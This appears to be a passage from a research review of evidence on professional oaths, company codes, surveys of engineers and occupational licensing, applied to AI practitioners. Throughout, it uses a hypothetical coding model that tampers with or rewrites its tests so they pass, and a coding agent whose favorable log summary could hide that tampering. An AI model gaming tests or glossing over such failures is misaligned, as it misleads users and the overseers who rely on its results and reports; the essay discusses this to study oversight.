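|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| "I will provide honest information in this study" (the plain oath) | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Honest information "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% |
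| "I understand that misreporting is forbidden in this study" | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| "I hereby swear upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% |

After correction for multiple tests, ten of the oaths did significantly better than no oath, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The best one named the exact act people might be tempted to lie about, and nearly halved the tax lost to cheating, from 21.9 to 11.6 percent. Appeals to honour, character and trust did little. This fits the difference between clauses that inspire and clauses that a board can check. If the result carries over to engineers, a duty to "contribute to society" should change behaviour less than a declaration such as "I have read a sample of the training logs and reported any case in which the model altered a test".

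The evidence for that ranking is weaker than it looks in the table. None of the oaths did significantly better than the plain one after correction, even with nearly a thousand people in each group. The best of the 21 results is also probably partly due to luck, and adjusting for this reduced the top effect from 8.5 to 7.4 points. Neither the researchers on the project nor outside experts, lay people or AI models predicted the order of the oaths with any accuracy.

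It is also uncertain whether swearing the oath itself caused the effect. The oath about misreporting included a clear statement that misreporting was against the rules, which the group without an oath did not read. Zickfeld and colleagues did not test the same sentences without the commitment. This matters for a profession because, if clear information is enough, a company can simply tell its engineers what it expects without asking them to swear an oath.

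The small stakes make this result hard to apply to an AI company. Participants earned 49 pence on average, so someone who reported no income at all saved about 17 pence in tax. An oath that makes people slightly more reluctant to lie can easily change a decision worth 17 pence, but it would have to make an engineer far more reluctant to change a decision with 2 million dollars of equity at stake. Participants also took the oath only minutes before reporting their income, and they did slightly better when they took it directly before reporting than when they took it before the sorting task. An engineer who swears an oath at graduation may not face the relevant choice for ten years.

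### Reminding Dutch bankers of their oath

Researchers in the Netherlands have studied a professional oath among people doing their ordinary jobs. Since 2015, Dutch law has required everyone who works in the financial sector to swear or promise, among other things, to "make the customer's interests central", and a disciplinary system enforces the oath. For *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent 51 trained actors to pose as customers at 201 bank branches.

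Each actor asked for advice about buying a car for 8,000 euros. The actor had 12,000 euros in savings and no particular plans for the money, but was thinking of taking out a loan. A standard Dutch guide recommends keeping about 3,800 euros in reserve for someone in that position, so the savings were enough, and a loan would mean needless interest and fees. The researchers randomly assigned the branches to three versions of the visit, with 67 branches in each:

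- In the control version, the actor simply described the situation. 31 of the 67 advisers (46.3 percent) recommended the loan more strongly than the savings.
- In the direct version, the actor first mentioned having heard about the banker's oath and asked what it was for. The number fell to 20 (29.9 percent).
- In the indirect version, the actor complained that their own bank seemed to put profits before clients, and asked how this bank protected its clients' interests. The number was 24 (35.8 percent), which was not significantly different from the control.

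Weitzel and Kirchler's data hardly support their conclusion that mentioning the oath does more than draw attention to the customer's interests. The direct and indirect versions differ by four advisers, which could easily be chance. Even the comparison between the direct version and the control is rather fragile, because although it passes the usual significance test, a simple 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from almost nothing to about 33 points.

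All of the advisers had already sworn the oath, so the experiment tests a reminder and can't show what the oath itself achieved. Swearing it did not stop nearly half of the advisers in the control group from steering the customer towards the loan. The researchers also asked 122 Dutch policy experts, many of them in regulation and supervision, to predict the results. The experts overestimated how well reminders would work. Weitzel and Kirchler cite one other relevant trial, in which a Dutch bank's ethics training had no measurable effect on the advice its staff gave.

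Of all the experiments on oaths, this one comes closest to working life, since the advisers didn't know they were being studied. But the reminder came from the person across the desk, whom bad advice would harm and who might complain about it. Engineers who train models seldom meet anyone in that position. The pressure on the advisers was also fairly mild, because Dutch advisers are not allowed to earn commission on such loans. Pushing one helped their targets and career prospects but not their immediate pay.

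Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023) used a laboratory game between financial advisers and investors to test whether oaths make people trust those who swear them. They found that oaths were neither sufficient nor necessary for investors to trust an adviser, because investors ultimately relied on their own experience.

### Reminding machine learning engineers about bias

Unlike the experiments above, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) examined what people build. The trial involved about 400 machine learning engineers. Roughly 80 percent were taking a university machine learning bootcamp, and the rest were more experienced freelancers. Each had to write an algorithm that predicted people's mathematical ability from the details on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 new people whose real test scores the researchers knew.

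The engineers in the control group received training data with a realistic flaw. The people in the data were not representative of the people whose scores the algorithm had to predict. A second group received representative data. A third received the flawed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased. A fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting the problem.

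Better data did the most to reduce bias, and about a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their random scatter, but did little to reduce the systematic error it was meant to address. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced the bias, but most of those given it did not follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

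This is the best evidence on the last of the four links, between what practitioners do and what the system does. It suggests that a reminder can make practitioners more careful without solving the problem, because they also need to know a fix that works. Engineers who scored low on a psychological test of gender bias did not write less biased algorithms, so selecting people with good attitudes for the profession might not produce better systems. Machine learning agents, which now do some of this work, show a similar pattern. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026) found that detailed instructions about fairness changed the agents' methods but did not make the resulting models fairer.

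The result applies to alignment failures better than any result from banking or tax games, but still imperfectly. Nobody was pressing these engineers to ship a biased algorithm, so the trial tested their attention and skill, not their willingness to refuse an order. Biased data is also a well-understood problem with published remedies, but many alignment failures have no equivalent of the guide.

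### An experiment on alignment failure

A good experiment on machine learning practitioners would give them a real job in which a model misbehaves and they are worse off if they report it. For example, researchers could hire practitioners to train a small model that repairs software, in a setup where the model reliably learns to tamper with the tests. Anyone who read the logs would see the tampering. Each practitioner would have to sign a short report on whether the model was ready for release, and would earn a bonus if it was ready by Friday. They could fix the problem, for example by preventing the model from writing to the test files, but doing this and retraining the model would take until Monday.

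The practitioners couldn't know the purpose of the study until afterwards. An ethics board would have to approve the deception, as one did for the fake customers in the Dutch banks. The researchers could record whether each practitioner opened the logs, reported the tampering and withheld approval. They could also run the delivered model on new programs and count how often it still tampered. If a code made more people report the problem but the delivered models were no better, the failure would lie in the last step, from what practitioners do to how the model behaves.

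The experiment could compare three groups. The first might receive only a general statement that the company cares about ethics, as in the study by McNamara and colleagues. The second would read a precise clause requiring engineers to check the logs and report tampering, and the third would read the same clause and sign it. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of promising to follow the clause from the effect of knowing what it says, which the oath experiment could not do. Some participants should read the clause weeks before the job begins, because professionals normally read their codes well in advance.

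Researchers could also vary the bonus at random to measure the code's effect in dollars. If no sanction is possible, an engineer refuses when the bonus R is smaller than the moral cost M. Suppose half of the engineers without the clause refuse to approve the model when the bonus is 200 dollars, and half of those with the clause refuse when it is 300 dollars. The clause has then added about 100 dollars to the typical engineer's moral cost. This estimate could not simply be scaled up to millions of dollars. But if a code made no difference at 200 dollars, there would be little reason to expect it to make one when an engineer's whole fortune was at stake.

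Such a trial would need many more people than any study of developers so far. To detect a change from 50 to 40 percent with 80 percent power, each group needs about 390 practitioners. Researchers could assign whole teams to keep colleagues from showing one another the clause, but they would then need more people, because teammates tend to act alike. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates, each group needs about 660 people, or 1.7 times as many (1 + 7 × 0.1).

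A realistic version would now also have to let practitioners use coding agents. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) proposes testing whether developers notice fewer ethical issues when they work with such agents. If an agent reads the logs and writes a favorable summary, the practitioner may never see the tampering, so a clause about reporting it would have no effect. The researchers could give some practitioners the raw logs and others the agent's summary.

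A large AI company could run a similar trial on its own staff, with real careers at stake, by randomly choosing which teams must sign a specific declaration before an internal release. Before seeing the results, it would have to commit to publishing them. The trial could cover only routine decisions, of which there are hundreds, because a company releases its most powerful models only a few times a year. That is far too seldom for an experiment on who refuses to approve them.

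## Surveys and interviews: what practitioners know, want and can do

Surveys and interviews let researchers study people in their ordinary jobs, with real bosses, deadlines and pay, but researchers learn only what those people choose to tell them. The largest body of this research covers companies' own codes of conduct, in industries from hotels to petrochemicals. Newer studies cover what has worried software and AI engineers at work and what they did about it.

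### Companies that have codes

Kaptein and Schwartz, in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008), collected 79 empirical studies of whether company codes work. Researchers found codes effective in 35 percent of the studies and weakly effective in another 16 percent. They found no significant relationship in 33 percent and mixed results in 14 percent. In one study, codes seemed to do harm.

This tally can't settle the question, because it counts an opinion poll of managers the same as a careful comparison of companies. In 61 percent of the studies, researchers asked people how they perceived practice. Only four studies used more or less objective data, such as lawsuits or the scale of misconduct. Questionnaires also tended to give more favorable results than other methods, especially when researchers asked people to rate their own company's code. In one such survey, 91 percent of managers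 said they were satisfied with their company's code.

Two studies used records instead of opinions and reached different results. One compared 485 American manufacturers and found that those with codes faced slightly fewer civil actions from four federal agencies between 1973 and 1980, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other found that damage to company vehicles at Schiphol airport in the Netherlands fell by 25 percent in the six months after a new code was introduced. This is weak evidence because the study covered only one employer, and other changes at the airport could have caused the fall. Kaptein, a co-author of the airport study, had also helped more than 40 companies develop codes as a director at KPMG.

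A meta-analysis improves on counting studies by combining the sizes of their effects. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) did this for more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work, and separated having a code from enforcing it. According to *Effective, but not all the time*, a later paper on code design, the meta-analysis found that having a code was associated with less ethical intentions and behaviour, while enforcing one was associated with more ethical intentions and behaviour. The later paper also notes that a newer review found mostly positive results for codes, so the negative result for having a code remains in dispute.

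The second half rests on few studies, as *Good apples in good barrels* points out. That paper also reports that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do, which weakens the case for relying on a disciplinary body to restrain careless people.

Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, examined the content of companies' codes, how often and how well companies communicated about them, and whether senior and local managers made them part of the organisation. Together with the existence of a code, these factors explained 32 percent of the variation in the unethical behaviour that people had observed. The existence of a code explained very little by itself, and under some conditions codes backfired. A 1994 survey by the Ethics Resource Center suggests that one such condition is having a code and nothing else. Employees thought worse of conduct at their workplace in that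 case, and better of it when the company also had ethics training and an ethics office.

These findings are roughly what one would expect given what employees stand to lose by refusing work they object to, since a code that nobody enforces can only work through their consciences.

### Why these correlations may mislead

In many of these studies, the same person reports both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. One team surveyed 766 American workers, 465 of whom said their company had a code, and asked the same workers how ethically people at their company behaved. A worker who likes the company may rate it highly on everything.

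An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose every company enforces its code equally and has the same amount of misconduct. Half of the employees like their employer and half resent it. Among the contented half, 70 percent say the company enforces its code and 30 percent say they have seen misconduct. Among the resentful half, the two figures are reversed. If the two answers are unrelated within each half, 42 percent of those who report enforcement will also report misconduct (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), against 58 percent of the rest (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Enforcement would appear to cut misconduct by 16 percentage points, although the gap comes entirely from how employees feel about their employer.

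Companies also choose whether to have a code. A well-run company may adopt one, but it may also train its managers and pay people on time, and would have had little misconduct anyway, so codes look better than they are. Kaptein and Schwartz point out biases in the other direction: a company facing legal action has an extra reason to write a code, and regulators may find a company with a code easier to pursue. The negative relationship in the meta-analysis could therefore mean only that troubled companies write codes.

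Kaptein and Schwartz recommended following many companies for years, before and after each introduced its code. In 2008 they knew of only three studies that had followed a code over time.

The finding about enforcement probably carries over to an AI company where the misconduct is familiar, such as hiding a bad test result from a customer. It is less useful for alignment failures, because employees can only tell a researcher about misconduct they recognize, as they would a bribe. An engineer who skimmed the logs and missed the deleted tests will truthfully report having seen no misconduct.

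### Awareness without the power to act

Researchers who talk to software and AI engineers have mostly concluded that the engineers see problems but can't do much about them. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". They interviewed AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities, and built their categories from the transcripts. One participant thought all of the concerns were valid but that "none of them get raised".

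The researchers name five barriers. The table's last column applies each to the model that tampers with its tests.

| Barrier | Meaning | How it might arise with the tampering model |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility fragmentation | Engineers work several steps away from the people who use the product | The engineer who sets the reward never meets anyone who relies on the repaired program |
| Compliance displacement | Tools and checklists take the place of ethical thought | The release form asks whether the tests pass, and they do |
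| Incentive misalignment | Leaders reward speed over rigour | Reading the logs delays the release and earns nobody a promotion |
| Financial displacement | Commercial pressure wears down ethical motivation over time | After several rushed launches, the team stops looking for tampering |
| Institutional skill mismatch | Employers ask engineers for ethical judgements that they have no training to make | An engineer can't tell whether occasional tampering is a reason to hold the model back |

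The first four barriers mainly stop people from acting. The last one concerns judgement, and it is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that more ethics training will not fix the problem. If engineers lack the training to make these judgements, some training should help, even if it is not enough. The researchers are more persuasive about what they call compliance theatre, in which a company produces the documents of responsible AI without practising it. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) drew on seven interviews and 51 survey answers and similarly found that ethical guidelines seldom reach the daily work of building AI systems.

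Vlasceanu and her colleagues report that the central category fitted every participant, whatever their experience, specialism or type of employer. That may show that the problem is widespread, but it may also show that the category is very broad, since it would fit almost anyone who has worried about something at work and not got their way. The researchers plan a larger survey to test the findings, according to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026).

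People whose whole job is AI ethics describe much the same position. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 ethics workers at technology companies. According to a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, product teams often consulted these workers shortly before a launch. The workers had no authority to require a fix, so they had to rely on persuasion, which worked with some teams and failed with others. Appointing an ethics specialist therefore does not by itself give anyone the power to stop a release.

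### What happens when engineers object

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) gives more detailed accounts of what engineers do next. The researchers asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were supposed to work on. In the summer of 2022 they received 115 answers, from people with an average of 17 years' coding experience, and they interviewed 21 of these people. They recruited on programming forums, on Twitter and in discussion groups about software ethics, so people with concerns to report were more likely to answer. The researchers say the results can't show how common any concern is.

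One interviewee had to write software that rounded off the coordinates of properties, which could have wrongly denied some owners insurance. He proposed that the software answer "maybe" for properties near a boundary, which would trigger a further check. The client said she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another interviewee, who worked on hospital software, thought a rushed update would endanger patients. He told his manager to write him up or fire him because he wasn't going to do it, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

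A third interviewee used their organisation's code of ethics as its drafters would hope. Worried that a job-matching application did not vet employers properly, they quoted the code to senior managers and asked them to spend more on checks or slow down. The same interviewee said that after they raised an ethical concern, a director told them that their contract ruled out dismissal but their career in the aid sector was more or less over. Protection against dismissal is worth much less in a field where everybody knows everybody, and the group of people who train leading AI models is also small.

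Several engineers who acted could afford to. One had received life insurance money after a father's death and no longer needed the pay. Others mentioned savings, a lack of debt, or parents who would take them in. Acting was harder for people with families to support and for people on American work visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose a job and don't quickly find another. These are differences in R, the cost of refusing in the earlier condition, and have little to do with how ethical anyone is.

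As Davis's theory predicts, one respondent who turned down a contract on ethical grounds saw the company hire someone else, and later wished they had taken the job and done it badly. Some respondents had quietly sabotaged their work, for example by deliberately writing a poor tool for evading spam filters. But one contractor heard that a client had cancelled the project after he left, and another interviewee believed that a project could not have survived his departure because nobody else on it had comparable skills.

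The outcome also depended on what the engineer objected to. Widder and colleagues distinguished concerns about a bug, a feature, a whole product and the purpose of the organisation, and found that those challenging the organisation's goals were harder to resolve. When an engineer reported a possible safety error in simulations of construction cranes, the engineer's colleagues welcomed the report, investigated and found a data entry mistake. But an engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising a concern that amounted to asking the founders to close the business.

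An alignment failure is more like the crane error, because no company wants a coding model that deletes tests. A practitioner who reports such a failure should therefore get a better hearing than a colleague who objects to military contracts, the most common concern in the survey. But the company may still reject the repair if it is expensive. One interviewee objected to an app that would track employees on their personal phones and suggested switching the tracking off whenever they left the work site. His manager agreed about the privacy problem but rejected the solution as too much work, and retraining a large model costs far more than that change would have.

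### How many engineers can intervene

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 57 percent said their employer's software raised ethical issues, and 38 percent of those who answered the question said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical.

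The researchers then put further questions to the 123 people who had reported issues:

- 61 percent felt that their employer valued their opinions on those issues.
- 19 percent rarely or never shared their views with more senior colleagues.
- 25 percent were rarely or never able to intervene.
- 27 percent said that sharing their views had rarely or never changed the product.

These engineers seem much less powerless than the ones Vlasceanu and her colleagues interviewed. Most spoke up, and nearly three-quarters of those who answered the last question thought that doing so had changed the product at least some of the time. The difference may come from the kind of issue. Olson and colleagues counted poor accessibility for disabled users and the energy consumption of software as ethical issues, and a manager can often fix poor colour contrast without missing a launch. Of the 22 respondents whose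 employers put release deadlines first, 14 said that this interfered with the team's attention to ethics.

The sample also differs greatly from the staff of a leading AI company. About a third of the respondents lived in Africa, partly because the researchers deliberately recruited more women and people from the Global South for their second round. Participants received about 11 euros an hour, which probably attracted few people who train frontier models. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an engineer at such a company could stop a release.

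In these studies, the main break is at the third or fourth link. The participant who said that nobody raises concerns was describing people who fail to act on their judgement. The engineer with the insurance software did act, but it changed nothing. A profession could help with the first problem by making it safer to speak up. It could help with the second only if someone had the authority to stop the release, like an engineer who can refuse to seal a drawing.

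These researchers did not measure the first link directly, because they asked about ethical concerns and not about codes. Olson and colleagues came closest. They asked whether ethical issues came up when people started their jobs, and 45 percent said they definitely did, while 14 percent said they definitely did not. If engineers already recognise the problems without having read a code, giving them one will add little. A code might still be useful to cite to a manager, if the manager has a reason to care.

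### Why engineers might blame their employers

Saying "I knew, but they wouldn't let me" makes an engineer look good. Interviewees want to look decent, and memory tends to make past doubts seem clearer than they were. Someone who hardly thought about a problem at the time may sincerely remember having been overruled. The managers might say, for example, that the engineer mentioned the concern once, vaguely, in a meeting about something else.

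*Excuses, excuses*, a philosophical article about the professional identity of AI developers, rejects the idea that developers have only a marginal moral role. It argues that the marketplace demands "thinking machines" from developers but has let them be unthinking about their own responsibilities, and that this is morally unjustifiable. On this view, saying that all the barriers are organisational gives developers another excuse not to act.

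A survey of people who have no employer yet gives this view some support. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Nearly all attended universities that teach ethics as part of the degree. When they ranked what mattered in a job, pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last of the six named factors, at 5.01. Professional development, work-life balance, location and workplace culture fell in between.

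The researchers also compared people's stated concerns with the companies they had applied to. If someone worried about military work but had applied to a company with military contracts, for example, the survey pointed out the conflict and asked for an explanation. Only 55 percent of people with such a conflict said they were now less likely to apply. Some of the others said salary and prestige mattered more, some put the responsibility on managers, legislators or users, and others argued that if they did not take the job, somebody else would.

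These students were already explaining why the responsibility lay elsewhere, though no manager had overruled them. But many feared they would not find any job, especially in Canada, where youth unemployment was very high. Applying to a company is also a much smaller step than releasing a system one believes is dangerous. The emissions vignette in the experiment with the ACM code is better evidence that judgement sometimes fails without any pressure from above.

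Abdalla and colleagues also asked students which view best represented their field, and the answers bear on Davis's claim that engineers need confidence in one another. While 22 percent were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, only 1 percent thought that the field was. The students could still be right about the field, because if only 22 percent of its members are strongly concerned, the typical member is not. The answers about harm to mental health are stronger evidence that students misjudge the field. Only 26 percent of them had no concern about it, yet 43 percent thought that the field had none. If the students resemble the field, many of them underestimate how many of their peers are concerned, and a code that most engineers visibly endorsed could correct that.

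Researchers can't tell from self-reports whether engineers who complain of having no power would use it if they had it. To find out, researchers would have to give some engineers the authority to stop a release and see whether they used it. Self-reports are also weak evidence of whether an engineer's objection was right, because interviewees' accounts seldom include an independent check of the system. This matters because a manager who overrules a mistaken objection has done nothing wrong.

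For alignment failures, the more serious gap is that interviews miss problems nobody noticed. Interviewees can only describe concerns they had, so studies built on those concerns will always find plenty of awareness. If a model tampers with tests in one run out of a thousand and no engineer reads that run, the failure lies at the second link or earlier and will never appear in an interview. To estimate how often this happens, someone would have to search old training logs for misbehaviour and ask the responsible engineers whether they had seen it.

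### Support for professional standards

Practitioners in Britain say they want firmer standards. In a 2023 survey of 1,304 IT professionals by BCS, the country's chartered institute for IT, more than half thought it very important that people in their occupation could demonstrate their ethical standards through some form of accreditation, Tech Monitor reported. Only 2 percent thought it was not important at all. BCS used the results to call for a code that would bind every technologist in a high-stakes role, and its chief executive compared the idea to the medical register, from which doctors can be struck off.

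In the previous year, 19 percent of the survey's respondents, or about 250 people, had faced an ethical problem while deploying a high-stakes system. Of these, 41 percent had no support from their organisation in resolving it, and just over a third had only informal support, such as a talk with a manager or colleagues. Thirteen percent said they had been threatened with discipline or dismissal for reporting concerns.

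Tech Monitor's article does not make clear whether the 13 percent refers to all respondents, which would be about 170 people, or only to those who had encountered a problem, which would be about 30. The smaller number is much more plausible, because 170 would be more than two-thirds of everyone who had encountered a problem, and most of that group chose other answers about how their organisation responded. Even 30 threatened people would matter, because colleagues who hear about such threats may become less willing to raise problems themselves. But the question covered high-stakes technology in general, so the figure does not measure retaliation over AI.

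In September 2026 Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, told a technology conference in Edinburgh that four out of five members wanted recognised ethics training or certification in AI (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). BCS members have chosen to join a professional body, so they are probably keener on professional standards than other practitioners. BCS also has an interest in the answer, because it would be an obvious provider of the certificates.

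Practitioners can easily support a voluntary certificate. Sharma's licence would require far more of them, and neither of the reported BCS results shows how many would support it.

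## Records from licensed occupations: does a licence improve the work?

The effect of licences on the quality of people's work matters more to the public than whether practitioners want a licence. Economists have studied this effect using records of deaths, misconduct and customer ratings from occupations that already require a licence.

Researchers can't measure the effect of a licence just by comparing people who hold one with people who don't. A licensed electrician may do better work because of the training the licence requires, but careful people may also be more willing to train and sit exams. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a change in the law. Suppose a state starts to license midwives, and maternal deaths there fall from 700 to 600 per 100,000 births. In neighbouring states without such a law, deaths fall from 700 to 650 over the same years. Deaths in the licensing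 state would have fallen by roughly the same amount without the law, so the law probably prevented about 50 deaths per 100,000 births, not 100. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The estimate can be wrong if something else changed in the licensing state at the same time, such as the quality of its hospitals.

Where no law has changed, economists can compare states that have strict rules with states that have lenient ones, though such states may differ in many other ways. They can also compare people who passed an old version of a licensing exam with people who passed the new one.

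### Midwives and maternal deaths

The best evidence that a licence can save lives comes from American midwives in the early twentieth century. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers 1900 to 1940, when 22 states began to require midwives to hold a licence. Women usually gave birth at home, with either a doctor or a midwife in sole charge. On average, about 648 mothers died for every 100,000 live births.

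The researchers had figures from before and after the law for 18 of the 22 states. In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each state and year:

ln(maternal deaths per 100,000 births) = β × (licence required) + state effect + year effect + controls.

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states such as Mississippi and California, and the year effect accounts for improvements that reached the whole country. The controls include the number of physicians, the rules for licensing them, and typhoid deaths as a measure of water quality. β measures the remaining change in deaths that came with a licensing law. With all the controls and a separate trend for each state, β was −0.077, a fall of about 7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 12 percent. At the average death rate, that is more than 45 fewer maternal deaths per 100,000 births.

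Anderson and colleagues checked the obvious alternative explanations. Deaths were not already falling unusually fast in the year before a law took effect. The laws also had no apparent connection with deaths from tetanus, or from sepsis outside childbirth, as would be expected if states had passed them just as everyone was learning to keep wounds clean. However, econometricians have since shown that regressions of this kind can mislead when laws start at different dates and their effects grow or fade, because early adopters partly serve as the comparison group for late adopters.

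Midwives attended perhaps 40 percent of births before the First World War. If the licensing laws did not change that share and affected only those births, deaths among midwives' patients fell by about 18 percent. Most of the laws required more than paperwork. California required a diploma from a recognised school and a state exam. New York City required midwives to attend at least 20 deliveries under a physician's supervision. Several states banned licensed midwives from using forceps or giving drugs. Mississippi, at the other extreme, judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor to difficult cases. Deaths may have fallen because the worst midwives had to stop, because the others learned to work more cleanly, or because they called a doctor sooner, and the overall estimate can't separate these explanations.

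### Stricter rules for occupations that already have them

Most other studies have found no such benefit. Anderson and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Kleiner and Kudrle that compared the teeth of US Air Force recruits. Recruits from states with the strictest dental licensing rules had no better teeth than recruits from states with looser rules, though there was evidence that basic dental work cost more under strict rules.

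*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020), the largest study of this kind, analysed more than a million requests for work on a website where people hire painters, interior designers and home renovators. Professionals could send the website proof of a licence, and after checking it the website put a badge next to their name. The check took a median of six days, and its length was more or less random, so comparing the days before and after the badge appeared separated the effect of showing a licence from the effect of being the kind of person who has one. Customers were no more likely to hire someone with the badge, but they were noticeably more likely to hire someone who had just received a first review.

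That result concerns what customers notice, but a licence could protect people who never look for it. Farronato and colleagues also scored how much education, training and so on each state required for each occupation. Under stricter rules, fewer professionals bid for each job and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the website again. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about the badge because it comes from comparing states. Ratings and repeat use are also poor measures of safety, as the researchers acknowledge. A customer may give five stars to an electrician whose wiring starts a fire ten years later, and even a very large sample of ratings may miss such rare and disastrous mistakes.

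Farronato and colleagues also reviewed earlier work and found that stricter licensing had rarely been shown to improve quality. Studies of electricians, contractors, dentists, accountants, physicians and Uber drivers had found either no effect or a harmful one. Teachers were among the exceptions, but the benefits went mainly to high-income areas. The journal version of their paper (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) adds some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes.

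Using birth records from 1989 to 2021, Kiser found that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent when states introduced licences for midwives who are not nurses. These licences gave mothers more choice of provider, although most licences reduce customers' choice. Kiser found little evidence that they affected the health of mothers or babies. Home births grew most among college-educated mothers and low-risk pregnancies, where a licence could prevent fewer deaths than it could in 1910.

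### An exam with less ethics in it

These studies treat a licence as a whole. A change in an American securities exam let researchers study one part of it, the teaching of rules and ethics. According to MIT Sloan, an association of securities administrators designs the exam, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority administers it. In 2010 the designers replaced some of the exam's rules and ethics content with technical material.

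Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared investment advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of a licensing exam. Those who had passed the older version, which covered more rules and ethics, were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct than those who had passed the newer one. The study covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives, according to Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019).

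Comparing colleagues removes the effect of the employer, since an aggressive sales culture would affect both groups, but not differences between generations. Advisers who passed the older exam began their careers earlier, many of them before the financial crisis of 2008, so the result depends on how well the researchers allowed for experience. The data also include only misconduct that somebody noticed. An adviser who knows the rules well may be more able to keep out of trouble without treating clients any better.

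Still, the finding is much more encouraging than the result of the experiment in which developers saw the ACM code and answered as they would have anyway. This is probably because people who can't do a job without passing an exam have a strong reason to learn its contents, while the developers in the experiment had no need to remember a page about a fictional company's culture. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that the exam affected what advisers considered acceptable as well as which rules they knew. Sutherland told MIT Sloan that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and raise the psychological cost of misconduct. That cost is M in the earlier condition for when an engineer refuses, and it is the hardest term to change by other means.

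Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave employers during scandals, and their departures predicted future scandals. If engineers with similar training did the same, outsiders could treat a run of resignations at an AI company as a warning. But the resignations would not fix the company's models, and the engineers who stayed might be the ones least concerned about the problems.

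All the advisers in this study had passed one of the two versions of the exam, so the study can't show whether requiring an exam is better than requiring none. It does support adding ethics to the syllabus of a licence that already exists.

### Why the results differ

The midwifery laws had more room to improve the work than most later rules. Before them, anyone could deliver babies for money, and many midwives had no formal training. Dentists already had years of compulsory education when their rules became stricter. Anderson and colleagues themselves note that the first licence in an unregulated market may have a far larger effect than a stricter one in a regulated market.

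Licences should help most where customers can't judge the work and where bad work does serious harm. A woman in labour in 1910 couldn't tell whether her midwife was about to infect her. A homeowner, by contrast, can see the streaks a painter leaves on the wall and warn the next customer in a review.

On both counts, AI looks more like midwifery in 1910 than like house painting today. Practitioners need no licence, and a customer who buys a coding model can see that the tests pass but not that the model has rewritten them. But the AI company hires the engineers, and it can judge candidates far better than a homeowner can judge an electrician. This makes a licence less useful for screening out incompetent people, which is one of the main ways it works. Suppose the least competent tenth of practitioners cause 30 percent of failures. An exam that replaced them with typical members of the other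 nine-tenths would reduce failures by 22 percent (1 − 0.7/0.9). If a leading company already turns those people away, the exam would prevent none of its failures. A licence would have to change how the company's existing engineers behave, as the ethics questions apparently changed how advisers behaved.

The midwives could also be taught a specific precaution. Childbed fever caused 38 percent of the maternal deaths in the study, and health officials knew that clean hands helped to prevent it. Two decades before it required a licence, North Carolina ordered midwives to wash their hands before touching a patient. No examiner could give engineers an equally dependable rule for training a model that never cheats, but an exam could cover more modest habits, such as keeping test files where the model can't write to them and reading a sample of the logs before release.

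Finally, a midwife usually worked alone, so a law about midwives directly affected the deaths the researchers counted. Dozens of people shape a large model, so a licence that slightly improved each person's work might have no visible effect on the model. For these reasons, the 7 percent fall in maternal deaths is more useful as evidence that licensing can work than as an estimate of how much it would achieve at an AI company.

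### The attempt to license software engineers

Software engineers have already debated licensing. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers became the first state board to recognise software engineering as a discipline that could be licensed. No exam in the subject existed yet, so the board admitted early applicants based on long experience.

ACM opposed licensing software engineers. In 1999 its governing council concluded that licensing would be premature and would do little to make software more reliable. The IEEE Computer Society was more sympathetic. In 2000 ACM withdrew from the two societies' joint work on defining what a software engineer should know, because it thought the work had become too closely tied to licensing.

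John Knight and Nancy Leveson, both specialists in software safety, argued against licensing in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, a 2002 article in Communications of the ACM. They had worked on an ACM task force on safety-critical software, where the argument for a licence is strongest. They objected mainly to using the existing PE licence. Its first exam tested general engineering subjects that many software developers had never studied and would not use, and there was no agreement on what made someone competent to write safety-critical software. A licence on those terms could exclude good developers and reassure the public without making software safer.

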